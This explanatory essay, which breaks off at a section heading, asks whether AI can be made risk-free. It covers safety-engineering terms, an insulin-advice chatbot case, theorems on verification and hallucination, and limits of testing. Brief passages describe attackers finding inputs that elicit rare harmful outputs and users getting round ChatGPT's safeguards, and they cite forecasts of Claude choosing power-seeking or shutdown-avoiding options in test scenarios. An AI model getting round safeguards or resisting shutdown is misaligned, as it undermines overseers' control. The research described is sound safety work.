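# Whether AI can be made risk-free, and how its remaining risk comes to be accepted

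## What "risk-free" and "remaining risk" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer medical questions, write software and run errands on the internet, and any of these uses can hurt someone. Engineers in older fields, such as aviation and nuclear power, have long assumed that they can make accidents rarer but cannot promise to prevent them all. AI companies now say the same about their products, and some of their leaders add that the public should put up with the remaining harm. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things" for the technology's benefits, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*.

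The moral claim that people should accept AI's remaining risk needs reasons beyond the factual claim that risk remains. Keeping the two claims apart requires a few terms, most of which safety engineers developed before anyone applied them to AI.

### One chatbot, from hazard to residual risk

A chatbot might answer questions from parents of children with type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes little or no insulin, so the family has to supply it. A parent sees a high blood sugar reading and asks what to do. The usual treatment is a correction dose of rapid-acting insulin. But that insulin keeps working for several hours, so giving more just an hour after an earlier dose, a mistake clinicians call insulin stacking, may push the child's blood sugar dangerously low.

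In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* (2026), Healey, Lee and colleagues tested whether chatbots account for insulin already in a child's body when advising on high blood sugar. They wrote 120 questions in which a caregiver gives a current reading between 250 and 400 mg/dL and asks what to do immediately. Four general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered all of them, and the consumer versions of Claude and ChatGPT answered a sample of 50. An answer counted as a potential safety failure if it recommended insulin at once without an adequate warning about insulin already in the body. Failure rates ranged from 34.2% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98% for consumer ChatGPT. When the question mentioned a recent dose or meal, failures became very rare in all four general-purpose models.

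The standard terms for describing such a case come from *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers know as Guide 51. It is a guide from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, for the committees that draft technical standards, on how to write about safety. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Here the harm is a child's collapse from low blood sugar. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The chatbot's tendency to advise insulin without asking about the last dose is a hazard, and it may go months without hurting anyone. Risk is the probability of the harm combined with its severity. The probability depends on how often people meet the hazard, how often a hazardous event (the second injection) follows, and what chance anyone has to avoid or limit the harm.

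An example with invented figures shows how these pieces combine. Suppose that among 10,000 questions, 2,000 come from parents who recently gave insulin but do not mention it. The chatbot recommends another dose to half of them without a proper warning. Of those 1,000 parents, 100 follow the advice and give a second injection. Most of them notice the falling reading and give sugar in time, but five children are admitted to hospital. The risk is five hospital admissions per 10,000 questions, or 1 in 2,000.

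A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. For example, Healey and colleagues propose that the system verify recent insulin before it offers a correction dose. If that check stopped nine in ten of the bad answers, and nothing else changed, the figure would fall to 1 in 20,000. This is the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place. It persists because a father may not know that the mother gave a dose at lunch, or because the model sometimes skips the check. A residual risk can be large, as it probably is for a chatbot whose only safeguard is a line of small print.

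ISO/IEC rank safeguards in a fixed order. Designers should first try to change the product itself to remove or reduce the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users. ISO/IEC's reason is that a protective feature of the design tends to keep working, whereas guards fail or people get round them, and users may not follow instructions. For the chatbot, the design measure might be never to discuss doses. The guard might be a check that withholds an answer until the parent has entered the last injection, and the information might be a notice telling parents to consult their care plan. Designers must also plan for misuse they can readily predict. Tired parents leave things out, so the developer cannot dismiss a missing detail as the parent's fault.

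Removing one hazard can create another. A chatbot that refuses to discuss insulin may leave a parent without help at three in the morning, and very high blood sugar can also threaten a child's life. An insulin check also does nothing about other drugs. In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, Etkin and Joralemon (2026) describe a test in which ChatGPT reported no interaction between the antiviral Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, a combination they say any prescriber would recognize as dangerous.

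Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply this scheme to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Developers should eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the risk from the rest. A "risk owner", the person or body responsible for managing the risk, then decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. They compare this remaining risk to that of a nuclear plant, where some chance of a radioactive spill remains because the plant runs on radioactive material.

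### A safe system can still carry risk

In a joint guide, ISO and IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". A safe product may therefore carry tolerable risk, and according to the guide, every product carries some risk. ISO and IEC think the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They would prefer standards writers to avoid the word where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

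Tolerable risk, in turn, is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It follows that two countries could examine the same diabetes chatbot, agree that it sends 1 questioner in 20,000 to hospital, and disagree about whether it is safe, with no error on either side. In its online vocabulary the IEC applies the same definition to electrical energy storage, and the entry, Electropedia's *safety* (2023), carries a note that intolerable risk should be defined case by case. So a developer who calls a model safe has told the public little until it names the criterion and who set it. (ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. British safety practice reserves "tolerable" for a risk that people put up with for a benefit, while those responsible keep it under review and reduce it where practicable.)

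The definition of "risk" varies too. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, uses the Guide 51 formula, which combines probability with severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition in *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, is similar but allows the consequences to be good as well as bad. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing all of an organisation's risks, is broader still and defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer Guide 51 for frontier AI because it focuses on harm to people. The choice matters in practice because a company that buys insurance against lawsuits has dealt with a risk to its own objectives without making the child any less likely to receive a second injection.

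### Known and unknown odds

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew a different distinction, using "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. Measuring a chance requires a group of similar cases whose distribution of outcomes is known from calculation or past records. When a situation is nearly unique, no such group exists, and people rely on judgment.

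Outside gambling, almost nothing fully meets Knight's standard of known probabilities. Hansson (2007) points out in *Risk*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, that the only clear cases are textbook ones, such as dice that everybody knows to be fair. Treating a real decision as one with known odds simplifies it. This is reasonable when the odds come from a machine part's long, well-documented failure record, but much less reasonable when they come from an expert's guess about a new type of part.

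A medical AI falls somewhere between the two. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2026 trial of an AI aid for clinicians, in which an expert panel rated 11 of 1,000 outputs (1.1%) unsafe and inappropriate. All 1,000 had come with red alerts, which the system raised when it judged the documented information to be incorrect or harmful, so 1.1% is not a known rate for its advice in general. The insulin study has a similar limit. Its percentages describe simulated questions and vary widely with the wording, and Healey and colleagues did not measure whether real caregivers would leave out the last dose or act on the answer. Their method could therefore supply one figure in the invented calculation above, but the rest would be guesswork. A developer that replaces the underlying model may have to measure these rates again.

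In the Guide 51 sense, the chatbot has a risk whether or not anyone knows how large it is. People can therefore call a danger "low risk" because someone measured it and found it to be small, or because nobody has looked very hard for it. The first is a much better reason for confidence.

### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

A developer designs, builds and trains an AI system, and a deployer puts it to use in a particular setting, as a children's hospital might with the chatbot. The Canadian government's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, from ISED, makes this distinction and notes that a deployer may also be the user. Otherwise the user is the person who types the question, here the parent. Civil society means the organisations outside government and business that watch over the public's interests, such as patients'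 associations. *Responsibility for AI* (Norhashim, 2026) also includes academics. Governments write and enforce the rules. Legal definitions can differ from these everyday ones. According to the text of the AI Act reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, a "provider" can be a body that develops a system or one that has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that commissioned a chatbot and put its own brand on it could therefore be a provider as well as a deployer.

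The child is on none of these lists. Douglas et al. (2025) distinguish between people who decide about a risk, people who benefit from it, and people who are exposed to it, and one person may belong to several of these groups. The developer and the hospital decide about the risk and benefit from it, while the child may benefit too but has no say and bears the injury.

### Four claims in one phrase

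Someone who says that AI cannot be risk-free may mean any of the following:

- No useful AI system has a zero probability of causing harm.
- Nobody can prove that a given system has a zero probability of causing harm.
- Removing all of the risk would cost too much.
- People ought to accept the risk that is left.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, as the diabetes chatbot shows, but people treat each one as if it followed from the one before.

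Even if every useful chatbot has some risk of recommending a wrong dose, we can still prove that some systems have none. If a hospital switches its chatbot off, anyone can check that it is off and recommends no doses, though it is then no use to anyone. For a chatbot in service, no sound proof can rule out a risk that exists. But missing proof is only a gap in the evidence, and does not by itself make a chatbot dangerous. A particular chatbot might never give a wrong dose, and 10,000 faultless test answers would still not prove it, because the next parent may put the question in a way that no tester thought of.

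Even if proof is unattainable, removing the risk may be easy. At a clinic where every family uses an insulin pump that keeps track of active insulin, the chatbot's advice on doses adds little, so the clinic can turn that function off and remove its risk while losing almost nothing. The guidance text *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* argues that attempts to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because failures cannot be eliminated and the attempt draws resources away from where they matter most. This is sensible advice for an organisation with many systems and limited staff, but it does not show that any particular system or function is too valuable to give up.

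At another clinic, the families live hours from a specialist and have nobody to call at night. Turning the function off there would remove all of the risk but leave parents guessing, and one could fairly call that too great a sacrifice. That does not mean the parents ought to accept 1 hospital admission per 2,000 questions when a check on the last injection would reduce the rate to 1 in 20,000, because removing most of a risk may require giving up much less than removing all of it. Even if the hospital adds the check, a parent might object that nobody told the families about the remaining danger or asked for their consent, and that the developer collects a fee while the child carries the risk. Douglas et al. would examine such a case for what political theorists call domination, in which other people's decisions harm a person who has no say in them.

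Guide 51 leaves that objection open because it defines tolerable risk by what a society currently accepts. A society can accept too much risk, or accept it on behalf of people it never consulted.

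## Whether AI risk can be eliminated in principle

Computer scientists, statisticians and sociologists have argued that nobody could remove all the risk from AI, however much a developer spent on safeguards. Some conclude that every useful system will sometimes cause harm, while others conclude only that nobody can prove a system harmless. Each argument depends on assumptions about the system and the kind of failure, and most of the arguments no longer hold when a developer builds the system differently or restricts what it does.

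### No procedure can sort every program

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved a theorem about what computers can find out about computer programs. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour (what it outputs for each input) that some programs have and others lack. "Never recommends a second insulin dose within an hour" is such a property. For AI, the argument runs:

- An AI system is a computer program.
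- Whether it is safe depends on its behaviour, and some programs are safe while others are not.
- By Rice's theorem, no procedure gives the right answer about such a property for every possible program.
- Therefore no procedure can sort every possible AI system into safe and unsafe.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers greater than 2 in turn and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, but no one has proved or disproved it. Anyone who could tell whether the program is safe would have settled the conjecture. A procedure that worked for every program would settle every problem of this kind, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists. An observer who sees the program take the forbidden action knows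 that it is unsafe, but a million steps without that action do not show that it is safe.

The argument from Rice's theorem is valid, but a developer only has to show that its own program is safe, not sort every possible program. That can be easy. For example, a chatbot whose single line of code replies "call your clinic" to every question clearly never recommends a dose. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts Rice's theorem but argues that developers can build AI whose outputs provably pass a stated test. They would start with components that provably have the required property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. One of the paper's designs adds a filter after the model, which replaces any answer that fails the test with an approved stock reply. This guarantee is only as good as the test, and Melo and colleagues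 say that writing the test is the main difficulty in practice.

The theorem also does not apply to a checker that sometimes declines to answer. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some safe AI systems cannot be proved safe within a given formal framework. Approving only systems with a safety proof would reject those systems, but it would not let any unsafe ones through, provided the proofs are about the right property.

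Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. For a model with a fixed input size and a fixed amount of computation, a checker could in principle try every input. This is impossible in practice, because even a 300-bit message, which is fewer than 40 characters, has more possible versions than the observable universe has atoms. Pérez-Acle proves that any always-correct checker for programs with a time limit must, for some programs, take about as long as running the program for the whole limit. So a developer who wants a proof has to design the model to allow one from the start.

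To estimate how often a checker would encounter a program that defeats it, Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs that refer to themselves, and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs are a poor guide to large language models, though. Although nobody designs these models to defeat a checker, they are not assembled from proven components, because training adjusts billions of numbers together. Rice's theorem does not rule out provably safe AI, but this does not make the models now in use any easier to prove safe.

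### Facts that appear only once

A statistical argument predicts actual errors in base models. A base model is what a developer has after pretraining, the first stage of training, which fits the model to a huge body of text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that such a model must make false statements at a certain rate, even if the training text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

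The proof needs two main assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, like birthdays, so that nobody can work out a missing one from the others. The model must also be calibrated, meaning its probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days that a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. A method that goes back to Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how often the next item will be new. By this estimate, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays were not in the training text. A calibrated base model answers these questions about as often as similar text would, but it can only guess among 365 dates, of which 364 are wrong. It should therefore err on roughly 20% of birthday questions.

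Kalai and colleagues give the exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples seen once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. With s = 0.20, E = 364 and N = 100 million, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% for a calibrated model. With only 1,000 examples, the third term alone is greater than 2, so the bound is negative and rules nothing out.

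A model that is far from calibrated can have a low error rate, because the last term, δ, is then large. Pretraining keeps δ small, since a model with systematically wrong probabilities could improve its training score by rescaling them. But developers then train the model further, which can change how often it answers. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that false statements are inevitable, and they find no statistical reason for errors on arithmetic or on facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never makes such false statements. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

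Kalai and colleagues attribute models' continued guessing to the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should abstain, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

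Current models differ widely in how often they guess. One common measure is the "hallucination rate", which *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* defines as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

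These percentages are easy to misread as overall error rates. Out of every 100 questions, Argon got about 48 right and 2 wrong, and declined the other 50. Carbon got 58 right and about 5 wrong. The rate also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on an earlier version of the test.

A low rate does not prove that a model is useful. In September 2026 the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. But guessing less need not make a model less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy when OpenAI cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra.

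The statistical argument therefore does not prove that AI must make false statements. It shows that one way of training produces them, and developers can train further or build something else. It also covers only one kind of failure. The chatbots that advised a second insulin injection failed to ask a question or give a warning, which is different from lacking a rare fact. Neither the theorem nor a habit of saying "I don't know" directly addresses that failure.

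### Behaviour that training makes rare

After pretraining, developers train models to avoid harmful behaviour, such as abusing users. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, making a behaviour rare is not enough to stop someone from bringing it back. If a model has any probability above zero of behaving badly in a given way, some input will make it behave that way most of the time. The length of input that guarantees this grows only logarithmically as the behaviour becomes rarer, so each thousandfold reduction in the behaviour's probability adds the same fixed amount to the length.

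Wolf and colleagues reach this result by treating the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. The bad part must have some weight in the mixture, however small, behave badly whatever the input, and produce text measurably different from the good part's. The user must also be able to enter a long enough input, and the model's internal settings must stay fixed. It is uncertain whether real models divide up like this. The researchers found behaviour consistent with the theory in Meta's Llama 2, but they had no natural way to extract the parts, so they used separately trained models as stand-ins.

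Training that reduced the weight of the bad part to exactly zero would remove the theorem's starting point, but this is hard to achieve because language models commonly give every possible string of text some probability. Kalai and Vempala make this observation about false statements and add that the errors will be rare if the probability is small. Rare failures may be acceptable to someone asking an ordinary question, but their rarity is much less reassuring when someone is searching for an input that causes one.

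The theorem undermines a developer's claim to have made a model safe against attackers by training alone, but it leaves out most of the system around the model. A deployer can limit the length of inputs, screen answers before users see them, and close the accounts of people who attack the system. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on length might help, and they recommend methods that control the model while it runs. None of these safeguards is certain to work, but the theorem does not show that they must fail.

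### Harm that the model cannot see

Even a model that always followed its rules could help someone do harm. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and that the details are attached, as thousands of honest emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model isn't given. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is therefore to have it refuse to write emails at all.

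Their argument applies only when a harmful request looks just like a harmless one, and they list exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can and should refuse to make them. They also exclude bad medical advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. The insulin failures show why, since a tester can see from the answer alone that a warning is missing.

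Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that developers need judgment to choose between them. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email scanners that catch phishing whether a person or an AI wrote it, but they do not call model-level safeguards useless.

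Safety engineers have long judged products in the setting where they are used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers assess for particular road layouts and speed limits. It contrasts this with work on frontier AI, which typically looks at dangers that are not tied to one use. If harm depends on the setting, a developer that releases a general-purpose model to everyone cannot rule out harm, because it does not control the settings. But a deployer can then remove some risks by narrowing the setting. For example, a hospital that uses a model only to sort incoming email can prevent it from sending phishing emails by giving it no way to send email.

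### Accidents that no single fault explains

Risk can also come from the way the parts of a system fit together. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He was concerned with technologies that are both complex, so that small failures can interact in ways neither designers nor operators foresee, and tightly coupled, so that one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. Perrow argued that such a system will have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because the structure of the system produces them, even if they are rare. Adding safeguards does not necessarily help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

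A second safety check adds little protection against errors in data that both checks rely on. Suppose a hospital connects its insulin chatbot to patients' electronic records and adds a second program that checks every recommended dose against the same records. One evening the records fall an hour behind and don't show a patient's latest injection, so the chatbot recommends another dose and the checker approves it. Both programs have worked as their designers intended. If each program missed one dangerous case in 100 and their errors were independent, both would miss only one in 10,000, but errors caused by shared records aren't independent.

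Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that ran dangerous operations with remarkably few accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. The high-reliability school, as this group is known, credited constant training, overlapping checks, and a willingness to let the person who knew most decide in an emergency, regardless of rank. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the high-reliability school, but Sagan uncovered a series of close calls and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

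Perrow's claim is hard to test because it sets no deadline, so even fifty years without an accident would not refute it. The high-reliability researchers showed that accidents can be very rare, but not that they can be made impossible. The two schools disagree about how far the risk can be reduced and what that requires, but neither gives grounds to promise that it can be eliminated.

The theory also allows for redesigning a system to loosen its coupling. A hospital does this if its chatbot only drafts advice and a nurse reads each draft before it goes out, though answers then take longer. Developers who let AI agents act on one another's output without a person checking it first are tightening the coupling.

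### Proving safety against a model of the world

The most ambitious reply to this pessimism is a research programme called "guaranteed safe AI", set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper calls for developers of the most dangerous systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. It argues that tests alone cannot supply one, because testers may miss failures and conditions may change after release. It gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that theory will make AI safer, as it did bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per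 decade.

Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a comparable guarantee, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For the insulin chatbot, the world model would include equations for how a dose lowers blood sugar over several hours. The specification might require that, after any dose the chatbot recommends, the child's blood sugar have less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for a low reading. The verifier would have to show that this holds for every combination of reading, weight and recent injection that the world model allows.

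Such a guarantee can leave some risk. Dalrymple and colleagues accept either a proof that the system will never break the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it will. The specification would contain society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally set through collective deliberation. Under the programme, people would therefore know how much risk remained, but someone would still have to decide whether to accept it.

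Critics doubt that the first two components are achievable outside narrow settings. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers people worry about most involve biology and human behaviour, which nobody can model accurately enough. In the insulin case, the proof might assume that the family's records are complete. If the mother gave a dose at lunch and told nobody, the child could end up in hospital even though the proof was correct.

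Defenders can answer that the world model should be cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for it to cover all the relevant effects and, where feasible, to overestimate them. A cautious model would assume that someone had given a full dose an hour ago unless the records ruled it out. The guarantee would then hold despite the forgotten injection, but the chatbot would refuse far more often, sometimes when a child needed insulin. That may be acceptable for a single drug with well-studied effects. But nobody has a list of the relevant effects, let alone a cautious estimate of each, for a general-purpose assistant that might write software or give legal advice.

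*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn the world model as they act, while also building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The agents could use the symbolic version to detect and correct departures from the specification. Engineers would not have to write the whole model by hand. However, the proposal is a research agenda, and its guarantees would depend on how closely the symbolic version matched reality.

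Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications in case one is wrong. They also accept that a technical solution would not be enough unless developers everywhere used it.

### What cheap proofs change

Until recently, critics could also object that formal proofs were too expensive, since verifying even a modest program could take specialists years. In 2026 AI systems began to write machine-checked proofs far more cheaply, which makes this objection much weaker for software.

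Proofs that are easy to produce mainly help with the verifier. A hospital could ask for a proof that its filter never passes a dose above a stated limit, or that the chatbot cannot change a patient's record. A developer could reject any program that its coding agents submit without a proof. These guarantees are worth having, and they are the kind Melo and colleagues had in mind.

The other two components, the specification and the world model, are no easier than before. Goldbach's conjecture can be stated in one sentence whose meaning mathematicians agree on, but there is no agreed meaning for "This chatbot will not harm a child." A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that an insulin dose limit is right for a feverish six-year-old or that the equations describe how the child absorbs insulin. Agents may help people write specifications and test world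 models against data, but that work depends on measurement and judgment, where errors are harder to catch than in a proof. Faster proving also does not remove the limit set by Rice's theorem, so there will always be safe programs that a given proof system cannot certify.

Proofs that are easy to produce could do some harm if people misread them. A certificate labelled "proved safe" sounds absolute, but it holds only for one specification and one world model, so both should appear beside the label.

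### Not building the system

A developer can eliminate a system's risk entirely by never building it. Perrow thought this was the right choice for some technologies and recommended that society abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The claim that AI cannot be made risk-free can therefore be true only of systems that someone chooses to build and use.

The option is most reliable before release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies. A deployer can also apply the option in part, by dropping one risky function and keeping the rest.

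But giving up a system removes only that system's risk. Another company may build something similar, perhaps with fewer safeguards. Families who would have used the hospital's chatbot lose its help, and some parents may ask a consumer chatbot instead, which may well leave out the warning about recent insulin.

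## How low a risk can be shown to be

A developer that releases an AI system has to show how risky it is, and the usual evidence is a series of tests in which nothing went wrong. Such tests support a weaker claim than most people expect, so even if a chatbot is extremely safe, its developer may have no way to show it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer puts n questions to a chatbot and every answer is safe. If each answer has the same probability p of being unsafe, and the answers are independent of one another, the chance that all n are safe is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

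(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean, independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

A chatbot that gives 10,000 answers without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a chatbot with that failure rate would pass this test about once in 20 attempts. At a billion uses a day, it would fail 300,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure.

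Even with a true failure rate of one in a billion, a system used a billion times a day would fail at least once on most days. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of uses, which comes to 63% here. That hardly matters if the failure is a rude reply, but it matters a great deal if the system gives someone working instructions for a weapon.

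A system must also be much safer than its developer claims if it is to have a good chance of proving the claim. In the invented insulin example, a check on the last injection cut the risk to one hospital admission per 20,000 questions. To demonstrate that figure, the hospital would need 60,000 questions without an admission. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 1 in 20,000 would cause three admissions on average over that many questions, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none. A chatbot ten times safer would have about a 74% chance. The questions would also have to come from real families, because simulated ones can't produce real admissions, so the trial would expose children to the risk it was meant to measure.

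### A million years of testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies these limits to software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. Engineers had usually required such systems to have a probability of failure between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of about 114 years to see a failure.

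One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on a small program, whose failure probability per input was 98% after the first bug fix and 0.08% after the sixth. At that pace, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine their outputs by vote. This gives very low failure rates only if the versions fail independently, and confirming independence at such low rates would take the same impossible amount of testing.

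The British software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If people know only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only about even. By the same formula, 99% confidence in the next 1,000 hours would require 99,000 hours without failure. Butler and Finelli quote Littlewood's conclusion that even if a system had achieved ultra-high reliability, "we could not assure ourselves of that achievement in an acceptable time". In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

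These results need adjusting for AI. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second and can rarely be run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could reach the same target in about 1.3 years if a system received only one input a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test. A chatbot is closer to this second case because its developer can run thousands of copies at once. Asking it three billion test questions would be expensive but would take far less than a million years.

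Somebody must still decide whether each answer is safe. If a clinician spent one minute on each of three billion insulin answers, grading them would take about 5,700 years of nonstop work. Developers therefore often use another AI model as the grader. This works well for failures the grader can detect, but a grader that can't detect the danger of insulin stacking will pass every answer that recommends it.

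### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was bad. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives the harmful output in response. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably look harmless in a single trial, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%.

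For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries intended to extract instructions for making it. They drew small sets of these queries to represent a developer's tests and much larger sets to represent real use. They then used the ten highest elicitation probabilities in each small set to predict the highest in a larger set.

The prediction relies on a regular pattern in the riskiest queries. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest tenth have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−8, the riskiest hundredth at least 10^−6, and the single riskiest 10^−4.5. Each time the fraction becomes ten times smaller, the exponent shrinks by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 100,000 queries will have a probability of about 10^−2.5, or roughly 1 in 340. The developer may not have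 seen any harmful answers in the test, but an attacker who found that query and repeated it a few hundred times would probably get one.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers. The researchers also forecast how often Claude would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice scenarios. Their forecasts of the highest probability on each question were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

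A developer can use a forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten to find out that a safeguard needs work before anyone has been harmed. Such a forecast is much less useful for showing that a model meets a strict limit, since the true risk may be 1 in 1,000 when the forecast is 1 in 10,000. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation, and a smaller experiment looked at whole answers. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to extend that far, but checking it would require generating millions or billions of queries.

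### When use stops resembling the tests

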